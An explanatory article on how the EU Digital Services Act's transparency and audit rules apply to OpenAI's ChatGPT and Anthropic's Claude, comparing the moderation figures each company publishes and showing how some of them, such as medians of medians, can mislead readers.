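The Digital Services Act requires most online services to publish a moderation report every year. The report covers government orders, notices of illegal content, moderation the company does on its own initiative, complaints against its decisions, and automated tools, including their accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms must also publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months.

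Stricter rules apply once a service reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it as very large. It must then report twice a year, by the end of February and the end of August, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. It must also assess the risks it creates and undergo an outside audit every year.

Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in the stricter tier when it was designated in August. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold. The newer figure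 counts only people who use ChatGPT's online search features.

If OpenAI follows the usual calendar, its first report under the stricter rules could appear at the end of February 2027. The audit will probably take longer. The accounting firm KPMG noted that the shopping service Temu, designated in May 2024, had still not published an audit report in December 2025. If OpenAI took that long, its first audit report would not appear before spring 2028.

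Claude is not in the stricter tier. Anthropic said its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold for the six months to October 2025, but Claude has grown quickly since then. If it has 245 million monthly users worldwide, as estimated, about 18% of them would have to live in the EU for it to reach the 45 million threshold. The legal count may be lower, because the law covers only some of Claude's features.

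Article 20 requires online platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and forbids them to rely on software alone. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals need 85 people, so a platform that receives that many can't comply with only a few reviewers unless they spend just seconds on most cases. The rule may not cover every appeal to a chatbot company, for the same reason that Article 17 may not.

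### A checklist for the latest reports

An outsider needs at least five figures to judge a review operation: the number of flags, the share that people read, how long flags waited, the error rate in each language, and the number of reviewers. The table shows which of these appear on the transparency pages that OpenAI and Anthropic published for the first half of 2026. Both companies put their EU figures in separate spreadsheets based on the Commission's template, so the last column describes what the template covers. Maynard outlines the template's contents.

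| Item | OpenAI's page | Anthropic's page | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | No | No | Notices and actions taken, but not flags that led to no action |
| Share read by people | No | No | Actions taken by software and by people |
| Delay | No | No | Median time to act on notices |
| Errors by language | No | Worldwide appeals and reversals only | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated tools |
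| Staff | No | No | Number of moderators by language, required of very large platforms |

Anthropic's page is more informative than OpenAI's, which lists child-safety reports and government requests for data but has no count of bans or appeals. A figure missing from either page has not necessarily been withheld, because it may be in the spreadsheets, though these cover only the EU.

Even a complete set of EU figures would leave out the flags that reviewers dismiss or never open. If software raises a million flags and reviewers dismiss 990,000 of them, the template records only the 10,000 that led to action. If reviewers never open half the flags, the figures look the same as if they had read and dismissed them. The time to act on notices doesn't show whether flags went unread either, because it is measured from a report made outside the company. When CCDH sent 20 reports to OpenAI, it received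 one reply, after seven days, which didn't say which report it was answering.

Readers could easily misinterpret OpenAI's 2025 figures. According to its notes on the data, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so a large number of suspensions may include many people who never lost access. It also counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content.

OpenAI's published median delays can also be misleading. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by volume. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median delay of 96 hours, and two others have five notices each, with medians of one and two hours. The category's published median would be two hours, even though at least 500 of the 1,010 notices took 96 hours or more.

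OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible errors but gives no error rate for the company's reviewers. In that section, OpenAI says that internal experts regularly check the reviewers' work and that a new moderation model scored 42% better on a measure combining precision and recall. That could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.50 to 0.71.

OpenAI could improve its page most by adding figures for bans and appeals, as Anthropic does. Anthropic could divide its 11.4 million bans into fake accounts, unsupported regions and violations in what users wrote, and report appeals and reversals for each group. Readers could then see whether the higher overturn rate came from identity checks or from misjudged conversations.
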